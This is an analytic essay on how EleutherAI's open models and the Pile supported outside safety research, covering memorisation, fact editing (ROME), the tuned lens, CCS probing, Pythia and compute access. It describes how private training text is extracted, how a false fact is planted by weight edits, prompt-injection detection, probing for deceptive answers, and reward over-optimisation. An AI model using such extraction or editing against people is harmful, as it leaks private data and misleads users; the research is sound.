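A language model can reproduce passages from its training text, including private ones. Before 2022 nobody had a good estimate of how much of that text models memorised. The best-known attempt extracted text from GPT-2 and identified by hand about 600 memorised examples from its 40 gigabytes of training data.

Carlini and colleagues called a passage "extractable with k tokens of context" if a model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the k tokens that precede it in the training data, always choosing the most likely next token. Tokens are the words or word fragments that models read. Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the prompt "My phone number is" makes the model write "555-6789", that number is extractable with four words of context.

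Testing every passage in the Pile would have taken one graphics chip more than 30 years, so the researchers took samples. For each of ten lengths, from 50 to 500 tokens, they picked about 50,000 sequences, including both rare and heavily repeated text. One batch of 1,000 sequences, for instance, occurred six to eight times each in the Pile, and another occurred 724 to 861 times each. They gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) and counted a success only if it produced all 50 correctly.

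Three things made extraction more likely:

- **Model size.** Across four models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of sequences that the model completed. The fit to a straight line on a logarithmic scale was almost perfect. GPT-J is 48 times the size of the smallest GPT-Neo, which works out at a gap of about 32 points.
- **Repetition.** Models rarely reproduced text that occurred only a few times, and did so far more often as the number of copies grew.
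- **Prompt length.** GPT-J completed 33 per cent of the sequences after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after 450.

A larger model might complete a passage by guessing better, without having memorised it. To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent.

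These percentages are high partly because Carlini and colleagues deliberately oversampled repeated text. In a plain random sample, GPT-J reproduced the end of a 1,000-token sequence 7 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the largest GPT-2. From such results, they estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of the Pile.

The researchers repeated the tests on T5, a Google model that learns by filling in gaps, and on OPT, Meta's family of GPT-style models. Larger models memorised more in both families, but the amounts were very different. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters had memorised 3.5 per cent of the sequences that occurred 100 times in its training data, compared with 53.6 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did.

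EleutherAI's choices may explain part of the gap in memorisation between GPT-Neo and OPT. EleutherAI deliberately repeated the higher-quality parts of the Pile, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3's data, and didn't remove duplicates before training. Meta removed duplicates from OPT's data, but that data also differed from the Pile in other ways. Carlini and colleagues didn't have Meta's dataset, so they couldn't tell whether the cleaning or the different text caused the gap. GPT-Neo was therefore easy to use for studying memorisation, but it probably reproduced an unusual amount of its training data.

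Kandpal and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about duplicates without using an EleutherAI model. In their tests, a passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in a model's output about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once. A model trained on deduplicated text reproduced roughly a twentieth as much of its training data.

Carlini and colleagues had prompted the models with real training text, which an attacker usually doesn't have, and thought a practical attack would need "qualitatively new attack strategies". *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) revised that picture by showing how much an attacker could get from nine open models. The researchers extracted about 365,000 different memorised passages of 50 tokens from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, 445,000 from the 2.7-billion version and 591,000 from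 GPT-J. When they generated 500 times as much text from GPT-J, they recovered over 30 million, nearly ten times their own estimate of the minimum.

The 2022 paper lists Google Research as an affiliation for all six authors. Google had larger language models of its own, so the team would have had models to study without EleutherAI's. EleutherAI presumably gave them a family of models in several sizes, along with the exact text the models had learned from. With that text, they could have run the same test through an API if they could afford about a million requests and the company kept the model fixed.

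### Locating and editing facts

Meng and colleagues, who were at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion in Israel, are much closer to the researchers EleutherAI had in mind. They wanted to know whether a fact sits in a particular part of a network. Take the prompt "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", which GPT-2 completes with "soccer". Their method, causal tracing, works like this:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the hidden state at every word and every layer.
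2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "Megan Rapinoe". The model now gives a wrong answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved hidden state, and see how far the probability of "soccer" recovers.
4. Do this for every word and every layer, to get a map of which states matter.

Suppose "soccer" has a probability of 80 per cent in the normal run and 5 per cent in the noisy one. If restoring a single state raises the probability to 50 per cent, that state evidently carries much of the information needed for the answer. If the probability stays at 5 per cent, restoring that state alone does not help.

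Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the map had two bright spots. One was just before the answer, as expected, and the other was much earlier, in the middle layers at the last word of the subject's name. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between words, and an MLP module, which processes each word's numbers separately. Meng and colleagues also froze the MLP modules in their noisy state and found that the early spot depended on these modules. They concluded that the middle MLP modules retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

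To test this, they tried to rewrite a fact at that spot. They treated a matrix W in one MLP module as a memory, in which a "key" (numbers that identify the subject) retrieves a "value" (numbers that encode what the model will say about it). Their method, ROME, changes the matrix like this:

`W_new = W + u × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ`

Here k is the subject's key, and C records how keys usually vary, estimated from Wikipedia text. The column of numbers u is chosen so that the new matrix returns the desired value for k. As a simple example, suppose C has no effect, the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0, 1). The added part is then u × (1, 0). Multiplying it by the Eiffel Tower's key gives u, which changes the fact, while multiplying it by the Louvre's key gives zero, so the Louvre's stored location stays the same. Real keys overlap, so a real edit also slightly changes what the matrix returns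 for other subjects.

Meng and colleagues told GPT-J in this way that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Asked how to get there from Berlin, the edited model recommended a train to Rome. They then ran 2,000 such false facts through GPT-J and compared ROME with other ways of editing:

| Method | Prefers the new fact (%) | Still does when reworded (%) | Related facts left intact (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
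| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning with limits on the changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND, a second network that proposes the edit | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

The overall score is a harmonic mean, so a low figure in any column pulls it down sharply. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but badly damaged neighbouring ones. ROME avoided most of that damage, but it could change only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. For example, teaching a model that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle doesn't teach it that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

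Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored. On GPT-2 XL, the edits worked best at the last word of the subject and in the middle layers, which roughly matched the tracing results. That inference did not hold up when Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested it on GPT-J, fact by fact, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). The strength of the trace at a layer gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit, and an edit could succeed in a layer where tracing had not located the fact. The editing works, and the traces do measure something about how the model recalls a fact, but neither result confirms the other. The correction also supports the case for open weights, because another team could test the claim on the same model without asking anyone for permission.

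*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) extended the editing method to Mamba, a network with a different design from GPT-style models, and to Pythia, a later family of EleutherAI models.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which decodes a model's provisional prediction at each layer, is the clearest case of a method that grew out of trouble with an EleutherAI model. In 2021, the inventor of an earlier method, the logit lens, tried it on GPT-Neo, and it failed. No company had requested or approved this work. Two years later, Belrose and colleagues published the tuned lens to fix the problem.

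They also showed that the older method could be badly misleading. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it consistently favoured some words more than the model's final output did, with a discrepancy of four or five bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by less than a hundredth of a bit.

With a lens that worked, Belrose and colleagues could repeat an experiment that had been impossible on GPT-Neo. If a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, a model tends to copy the mistakes. Previous research on other models had found that predictions read from earlier layers are often less affected by the wrong examples than the final answer is. Belrose and colleagues found the same in two GPT-Neo models and in BLOOM, a public model from a different developer. With wrong examples in the prompt, accuracy peaked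 at roughly 40 to 45 per cent in an early layer, then fell to chance at the last one. This matters for safety research because the network seems to compute a better answer than the one it gives.

Their best-known application of the lens was detecting prompt injection in Pythia 12B. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine sets of multiple-choice questions, but this is less impressive because a simpler detector, which only checks whether the numbers in a middle layer look unusual, did as well on those five. The lens did clearly better on only one of the nine. On a test about the timing of events, it scored 0.74 at best and the simpler detector scored 1.00, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

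Six of the eight people on the paper listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, and CoreWeave supplied the computing power. The paper is good evidence that the models were useful for safety research, but weak evidence that outsiders would use them. Din and colleagues independently proposed a fairly similar method at about the same time, so the idea did not depend on EleutherAI's staff.

### Searching for what a model "knows"

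People who train chatbots often reward answers that look right to a human judge, so a model could learn to give false answers that convince the judge. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to identify true statements from a model's hidden states instead of its answers, using a method that wasn't told which statements were true.

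They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the model's hidden state for each version. Every "Yes" version has something in common simply because it ends in "Yes", so they subtracted the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and did the same for "No". Then they trained a small probe to turn each hidden state into a probability that the statement is true. Calling the two probabilities p(yes) and p(no), the probe tries to make this sum as small as possible:

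`[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min[p(yes), p(no)]²`

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from assigning 50 per cent to everything. The sum of the terms is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 if the probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", and 0.25 if it gives 0.5 for both. Burns and colleagues called the method contrast-consistent search, or CCS.

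The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true. A probe that gives 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" scores 0.01, better than the example above, even though cats are mammals. The method finds a direction in the model's numbers but doesn't identify which end means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated it using whichever labelling was more accurate, so even random guessing would score slightly above 50 per cent.

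They tested six models on ten datasets, covering things like film reviews, news topics and common sense. GPT-J was the only GPT-style model among them, and the results on it were poor:

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-J | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 53.2 | 62.8 |
| Its own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option | 56.0 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 61.7 | 71.2 |
| A probe trained on the correct answers | 78.1 | 83.7 |

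The average leaves out a sixth model, T0, which had trained on most of the test datasets. The last row shows that GPT-J's hidden states contained enough information to get 78 per cent right, while its own answers were barely better than chance. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the accuracy of the corrected answers and that 78 per cent.

The result that bears most directly on deception came from UnifiedQA, not GPT-J. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model held steady at around 83 per cent.

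Critics soon asked whether CCS finds knowledge. Subtracting the averages removes the most obvious difference between the two versions of a question, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most obvious difference need not be truth. Suppose every film review in the dataset ends with the opinion of someone called Alice. The property "this answer agrees with Alice" holds for exactly one of the two versions, so a probe that tracks it can push the formula's sum to zero. Such a probe would be right only as often as Alice is. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) belongs to the same line of criticism. Researchers still look for a model's beliefs inside it, but they no longer treat high accuracy on a test as proof that they have found them.

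### How many researchers used the models

In her 2023 statement to the US Senate, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman said that "hundreds of researchers" around the world had used the three model families to study how language models behave. The statement links to four papers, including the Carlini and Meng papers and a study of how word frequency affects GPT-J's arithmetic, but gives no count to support EleutherAI's figure. The figure is believable, but it covers any research on how and why language models behave as they do, which is a wider category than safety.

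Independent evidence of how researchers used the models exists for one field, the study of memorisation. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists the models used in that research and finds that GPT-Neo and Pythia are the most common. The Pile is by far the most common dataset. Because it is public, researchers knew it contained the Enron emails, and several studies tested whether a model would reveal details from these real people's correspondence.

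The evidence for interpretability and alignment is weaker. Of the 66 safety papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample, 22 relied only on openly released models, which could have come from any developer. GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest of the three, seems to have mattered least. Carlini and colleagues left it out because its training setup and tokenizer differed from those of the smaller models. Belrose and colleagues used it mainly to show that their lens still worked at that size.

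### What GPT-2, T5 or OPT could have done instead

EleutherAI was never the only source of model weights, and researchers who didn't need a particular large model could nearly always find one to study. GPT-2 was already public, and T5 came in sizes up to 11 billion parameters. Meta released its FairSeq models, which went up to 13 billion, at the end of 2021, about six months after GPT-J, and followed them with OPT in May 2022.

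Much of the work above could have been done with other models. Meng and colleagues did their main tracing on GPT-2 XL, where ROME's overall score was 89.2, against 91.5 on GPT-J. GPT-J let them check their results on a model four times as large. The check was useful, since a method that broke down between 1.5 and 6 billion parameters would be of little interest for the systems that worried EleutherAI, but the discovery didn't depend on it. If Burns and colleagues had dropped GPT-J, the average advantage of CCS over the models' own corrected answers would have shrunk from 4.0 points to 3.6, and they would have had no GPT-style model unless they replaced it with GPT-2 or OPT. *TruthfulQA* would have lost one of its four model families.

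The logit lens is a slightly different case, because researchers needed a second model family to test it on. They found that it failed on GPT-Neo in 2021, when they had very little choice of similar but separate models on which to check a finding from GPT-2. The old lens also failed on BLOOM and OPT, which were available by 2023, so somebody would have noticed the problem eventually.

Carlini and colleagues' study is the hardest to imagine without EleutherAI. They needed GPT-style models of several sizes, all trained on the same text, and access to that text. OpenAI had never released GPT-2's training data. T5's dataset was public, but T5 learns differently, memorises far less, and showed an erratic relationship between how often a text was repeated and whether it was memorised. In the Stanford models used by Kandpal and colleagues, the larger model leaked more, but two sizes, both under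 350 million parameters, were not enough to draw a reliable curve. Meta released the FairSeq weights without the training data, so Black and colleagues could not use those models to check the finding about word frequency and arithmetic.

Researchers, some of them well outside the AI companies, did use the models for safety research. In most of the prominent cases, EleutherAI's weights made a good result more convincing or allowed it to come sooner, but were not necessary for it. The clearest exception is the study of memorisation, where the resource that was hard to find elsewhere was the Pile, the dataset used to train the models.

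## What weights alone do not provide: training data, checkpoints and computing power

Carlini and colleagues could measure memorisation because EleutherAI had published its models' training text. A model's weights don't include that text, a record of the order in which it was used in training, or the computing power needed to run the model. Outsiders can therefore have the weights and still be unable to do the study they had in mind. Michaelov and colleagues wrote that explaining a model from its internals sometimes takes training data or code as well. A fully open model, unlike one that is only open-weight, comes with its training data, its code and usually its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

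### Counting numbers in the Pile

GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers correctly 76.9 per cent of the time without any worked examples in the prompt. It might have learned how to add or been repeating sums from its training text. OpenAI searched that text for phrases such as "NUM1 plus NUM2", found few, and argued that memorisation probably didn't explain the result. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) used a much cruder statistic, how often a number occurs in the training text. They reasoned that a model that has learned to multiply should handle 23 about as well as 24, even if one appears more often than the other.

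They tested GPT-J like this:

1. Count how often every whole number of fewer than seven digits occurs in the Pile.
2. Take common numbers below 100 and pair each with the numbers from 1 to 50, which gives 5,000 questions such as "What is 24 times 18?"
3. Put the questions to the model after 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 worked examples, and average the results over five random choices of examples.
4. Rank the first number in each question by how often it occurs in the Pile, and compare the two ends of the ranking.

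They called the difference the performance gap:

`gap = accuracy on the most common 10% − accuracy on the least common 10%`

| Worked examples | Multiplication: accuracy (%) | Multiplication: gap (points) | Addition: accuracy (%) | Addition: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 89.6 | 16.3 |
| 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 16.4 |

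A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J got at least 77.6 per cent of the multiplications right when the first number was among the most common, and at most 22.4 per cent when it was among the least common. Even the least common numbers occur in the Pile on the order of millions of times. The gap closed on one very easy task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. After eight examples, GPT-J was almost always right, regardless of how common the number was.

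Razeghi and colleagues didn't claim that frequency causes the gap. Common numbers differ from rare ones in other ways too. For instance, 10 and 50 are also easy to multiply by. But the result casts doubt on treating a high score on an arithmetic test as proof of reasoning, and the same doubt applies to safety tests. Someone checking a model for a dangerous ability wants to know whether it can work out something new or only does well on familiar material.

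The study only needed GPT-J to answer questions, which it could have done through an API. The researchers could have put the same questions to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, but they could not have counted anything in its training data, which OpenAI kept private. Publishing GPT-3's weights would not have solved this, just as publishing the weights of Meta's FairSeq models had not. Still, Black and colleagues saw no reason why the pattern would not hold in GPT-3 and the FairSeq models.

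### The checkpoints nobody asked for

The Pile shows all the text a model was trained on, but researchers also need checkpoints to find out when the model learned something. EleutherAI's volunteers wanted to archive every checkpoint of GPT-NeoX-20B for this purpose, but the disk was too small, so someone had to keep moving files to other storage by hand. The volunteers forgot to do this more than once, and each time the training run crashed.

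EleutherAI had checkpoints from every 1,000 steps of the model's 150,000-step training run and promised to share them with anyone who asked. In a retrospective that also covers the end of 2022, EleutherAI reported receiving "zero serious requests" for them.

The group didn't explain this, but there are some likely reasons. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint takes up about 40 gigabytes, so the full set would take up about six terabytes. Having to ask for the checkpoints may have put some people off. And a researcher with checkpoints from only one model can't tell whether a pattern depends on the model's size. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were poorly suited to such a comparison, because EleutherAI had trained the models on slightly different data, in different orders, and had saved checkpoints inconsistently.

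By then EleutherAI had less reason to train large models. Within a year of its release, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied with two others as the sixth-largest freely available language model, and the largest was the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI concluded that researchers no longer relied on it for access to large models, and that it could now do the research it had wanted the models for "in the first place".

### Pythia

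EleutherAI next released a set of models for researchers to study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed, for a total of 16 models. All models trained on the same version of the data received the same text in the same order.

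Each model has 154 checkpoints. One was saved before training began, ten during the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest, and the other 143 at every thousandth step after that. Of the other public model families the team compared, GPT-Neo had the most checkpoints, with at least 30 per model. BLOOM had at least eight and Meta's OPT at least two. EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs the exact text a model was trained on at each step. The team put consistency ahead of performance, so they used the same design at every size, even where they expected it to make the small models worse.

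Researchers used Pythia to test when accuracy begins to depend on how often terms appear in the training data, an effect that Razeghi and colleagues had found. They put arithmetic and general-knowledge questions to checkpoints of each model size, counting terms only in the text each checkpoint had been trained on. In the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, the effect appeared only after 65,000 steps, about 45 per cent of the way through training. The smaller models mostly didn't show it, but they rarely answered correctly, so this isn't evidence of better reasoning. The researchers couldn't have found this with GPT-J, which has the right training data but lacks frequent checkpoints.

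That result is still a correlation. To test for a cause, a researcher has to change the training data, and Biderman and colleagues did this for gender bias. They went back to a checkpoint 7 per cent before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and trained the model again from there. Everything else about the text stayed the same, including its order. They did this with models of four sizes and tested them on WinoBias, which measures whether a model links occupations with the stereotyped gender. The retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers at every size, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, ended up biased the other way. Because only the pronouns had changed, they very probably caused the difference. An outsider with only the final weights could fine-tune a model on altered text, but could not rerun part of its original training.

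A third experiment tested whether a developer could protect private data by placing it at the start of training. Several members of the team had expected models to memorise more of the text from late in training. The team gave each model the first 32 tokens of every sequence in its training data and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread roughly at random through the training data, so moving a passage doesn't protect it. The team still suggested putting sensitive text at the start, because the developer might then notice the memorisation before training is over.

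### Who uses Pythia

EleutherAI released the models on 16 December 2022. Within a week, two papers had cited them and a dozen people had written in enthusiastically. Researchers were still using them almost four years later, when the models were very weak by current standards.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models to study the output matrix, the W of the logit lens, which a model has to learn during training. They gave an early checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", and it wrongly preferred "is" as the next word. When they multiplied the same hidden state by the matrix from the end of training, the preferred word became "are". The early model's hidden state already contained the information needed to choose correctly, but its output matrix could not yet convert that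 information into the correct prediction.

Someone who uses a model's answers to judge when it gained an ability may therefore put the date too late. The output matrix mainly reorganises very early, between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through Pythia's training, so the error probably matters more for research on how models learn than for safety tests on nearly finished ones. To check the cause, He and colleagues also trained four small models on Pythia's data in the same order. The researchers needed three things that EleutherAI had published, of which the final weights were the least important.

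*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses the release to compare pairs of models that differ only in their training seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. It covers two models at each of five sizes, saved at 29 points in training, for a total of 290 saved models. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints from a single model in the release to follow how its internal computation changes during training.

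Even a release this complete has gaps. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies the gradients used in training, but EleutherAI hadn't saved them, so the study uses the differences between successive checkpoints in their place. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) draws on Pythia's public training logs, but there are none for the two smallest models it covers. It also notes a defect in the checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter model, which outsiders could find only because they had the files.

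Most of these studies examine how language models learn and don't test a safety measure. They count as safety research only on a broad view of interpretability, which has some support in the field. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) devote one chapter of their survey of interpretability for AI safety, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, to how models change during training and another to tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. They hope such work will help people forecast a model's behaviour and intervene while it is still training. Biderman advised on the survey, so it isn't entirely independent.

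The studies covered so far needed quite different parts of a release:

| Study | Model's answers | Final weights | Training data | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing facts in GPT-J (Meng and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Arithmetic and number frequency (Razeghi and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| When the frequency effect appears (Biderman and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, in order | Yes |
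| Retraining with changed pronouns (Biderman and colleagues) | Yes | For comparison | Yes, in order | Yes |
| Development of the output matrix (He and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | For the small models | Yes |

A company that publishes only a model's final weights makes the study in the first row possible, but not the others.

### The cost of running a model

Black and colleagues warned in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper that publishing the model would not be enough, because promoting wide access to language models also means promoting wide access to computing infrastructure. They invited researchers who lacked suitable machines to get in touch.

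The first obstacle is memory. At two bytes per parameter, it is easy to work out how much a model's weights need:

| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 12 GB | One good gaming card |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 40 GB | Two top gaming cards or one workstation card |
| A model with 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | At least two 80 GB data-centre GPUs |
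| Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | 810 GB | At least eleven such GPUs |
| A model with 530 billion parameters | About 1,060 GB | At least fourteen such GPUs |

These figures cover only the weights, and fine-tuning takes considerably more. Servers often hold eight GPUs each, so a researcher studying one of the two largest models must also split it across several machines and make the experiment work on all the pieces.

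Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, measured how far the models researchers studied had fallen behind the models they could download. They started from the 411 works cited in a recent survey of interpretability and kept the 184 papers that examined the inside of an open-weight transformer. For each paper they noted the largest model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

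Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that scored below 40 per cent. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model researchers studied. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

The survey has weaknesses. Some older models had no MMLU score, so the team estimated one from models of similar size. The papers all come from the reference list of a single survey paper. The team also left out papers that studied only custom-built models, many of which are tiny, so the real lag may be larger than reported. Size is also an imperfect measure of ability, because developers have made small models much better. Even so, the finding is a problem for EleutherAI's argument, because companies had released powerful models and most of these researchers weren't studying their internals.

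### A shared machine for researchers

The team thought engineering and hardware were part of the explanation, and built a service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to deal with both. NDIF keeps large open-weight models loaded on a shared cluster so that researchers don't have to run their own copies.

A researcher first downloads an outline of the model, which gives the shape of every part but none of the weights. They then use a software library called NNsight to write an experiment against this outline, such as "set these three neurons in layer 16 to 10, and return the output". The library turns the code into a list of operations, each matched to the point in the model where it applies, and sends the list to the cluster. The cluster runs the model, carries out the operations at those points and returns only the values the researcher requested. In one of the team's examples,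 changing three neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 reverses the meaning of the model's output, so it might write "lie" instead of "truth".

Many people can share one copy of a model because no experiment changes it permanently. Sending work to the cluster takes a little time, but it saves the researcher from waiting for a large model to load. In the team's tests, the remote service was faster for models of about three billion parameters or more.

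This is close to the structured access that Shevlane proposed for private models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to use the same system to let outsiders study closed models without giving them the weights. For now the service depends on released weights, which partly supports the case for releasing them, but it also shows that researchers don't each need their own copy.

The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, supplies the machines. By April 2026 the service was open and free to use, and it had a browser tool for people who don't write code. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computing is only for people in education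 and research who have an American affiliation or collaborator. Anyone else can use the software but has to find their own hardware, and that would include many people like EleutherAI's original volunteers.

### Do researchers want bigger models?

The survey counts what researchers did but can't show why. They may have been unable to run larger models or preferred small ones, which are quicker to experiment on and easier to understand.

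There is good evidence that researchers use small models partly by preference. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) analyses 51 checkpoints of the smallest model in Pythia's main release, using Apple hardware. The comparison of 290 saved models mentioned above would have needed far more computing power with models the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Bucknall and Trager's finding about toy models also supports this, since immature techniques were part of the reason researchers used them. In another field, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, advise sociologists to start with small, open models so that other people can repeat the work.

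The 40 per cent threshold also makes hardware a less convincing excuse, because researchers did not need a cluster to run a model that passed it. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model released in September 2023, scored about 60 per cent on MMLU. Its weights take up about 15 gigabytes, not much more than GPT-J's. Some of the papers in the survey appeared before Mistral 7B, and others were probably well under way by then. But a researcher who could run GPT-J and wanted a more capable model soon had one that would run on similar equipment.

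Lack of hardware is a much better explanation for why researchers don't use the largest models. A university group might choose a small model for most of its work and still want to check the result on a very large one, as Belrose and colleagues did when they tried the tuned lens on GPT-NeoX-20B. It can't run that check without the hardware. Preference and cost are also hard to separate, since a small model is quicker largely because it needs less computing. Repeating the survey would help, now that some researchers can use large models for free. If they still mostly choose small ones, the cost of hardware was not the main reason.

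Researchers who study training have another reason to use small models. They need intermediate checkpoints and training data, and developers who publish those tend to train fairly small models. The largest Pythia model, for example, has 12 billion parameters. A much stronger model released with only its final weights would not meet these researchers' needs, even if someone else paid for the computing.

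Premise 2, that outsiders would do safety research if they had the weights, is therefore too simple. Weights led to research when people could also get the training data they needed and had enough computing power to run the model as many times as the experiment required. EleutherAI met both conditions better than most developers. It published the Pile before any of the models, and GPT-Neo and GPT-J were small enough to run on ordinary equipment. GPT-NeoX-20B best fitted the group's argument for studying large models, but no one seriously requested its checkpoints, while researchers quickly began using the smaller models in Pythia.

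The argument therefore applies poorly to companies that release a powerful model's weights but keep its training data private. With enough computing power, outsiders can look for facts inside such a model and try to edit them. They can't count how often something appeared in its training data or find out when the model learned it. The larger the model, the fewer outsiders can study it without a service like NDIF.

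## Whether findings on smaller open models carry over to the strongest ones

The benefit of EleutherAI's releases for alignment depends on premise 3, that findings from its models would carry over to stronger and more dangerous systems. Black and colleagues claimed only that the findings might carry over. In a forum comment that linked to their paper, an EleutherAI member wrote that the best outcome would be for research on the models to lead to new alignment techniques that still work on AI systems more capable than any human.

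The premise that findings carry over to stronger models is hard to reconcile with two of EleutherAI's other beliefs. The group believed that a weak model is safe to release, but the weaker a model is, the less it resembles the systems the group was worried about. It also wanted large models because they have many properties that, in the paper's words, "simply cannot be studied in smaller models". If GPT-2 lacks properties that GPT-NeoX-20B has, GPT-NeoX-20B may likewise lack properties of a model a hundred times its size. The argument holds only if a model with 20 billion parameters is large enough to show the behaviour that matters but too small to be a real danger, which nobody could check in 2022.

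Whether a finding carries over depends largely on what kind of finding it is. Where GPT-J stores the location of the Eiffel Tower is specific to GPT-J, so knowing it doesn't help anyone who studies another model. But people can try the procedure for finding and editing stored facts on any model they have. A study can also reveal a kind of failure that developers should look for in their own systems.

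### The paper's five research directions

Black and colleagues listed five lines of alignment research they considered promising, and by 2026 researchers had pursued all of them. Open models were central to interpretability and made one notable contribution to work on reward models, but companies did most of the rest with private models.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms a network has learned, and Black and colleagues hoped it would expose deceptive ones before they did damage. People inside and outside AI companies have built the field together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), for example, has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and several universities. Researchers also apply tools from private labs to open models. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, like the logit lens and the tuned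 lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. It uses gradients averaged over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, made it more reliable by sorting each layer's activations into clusters and giving almost no weight to the clusters that produced poor readings. They published the code and a demonstration on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model.

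A reward model scores a system's answers during training, in place of a human judge. Language models learn to predict human writing, so Black and colleagues thought they might represent human values well enough to serve as robust reward models. OpenAI and Anthropic made language models the standard reward models for chatbots, using their own private systems.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model, by directly raising the probability of answers that people preferred relative to answers they rejected. The team tested this on GPT-2 and two EleutherAI models, GPT-J and a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. Meta later used the method to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost 70 times the size of GPT-J.

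That method clearly carried over, but it didn't solve the problem of robustness. Leo Gao, one of EleutherAI's founders, studied this problem after he joined OpenAI. In 2022 he and two colleagues trained models to score highly on reward models of up to 3 billion parameters. The answers improved at first. With more training, the scores kept rising, but the answers got worse according to the larger model that the reward models were trained to imitate.

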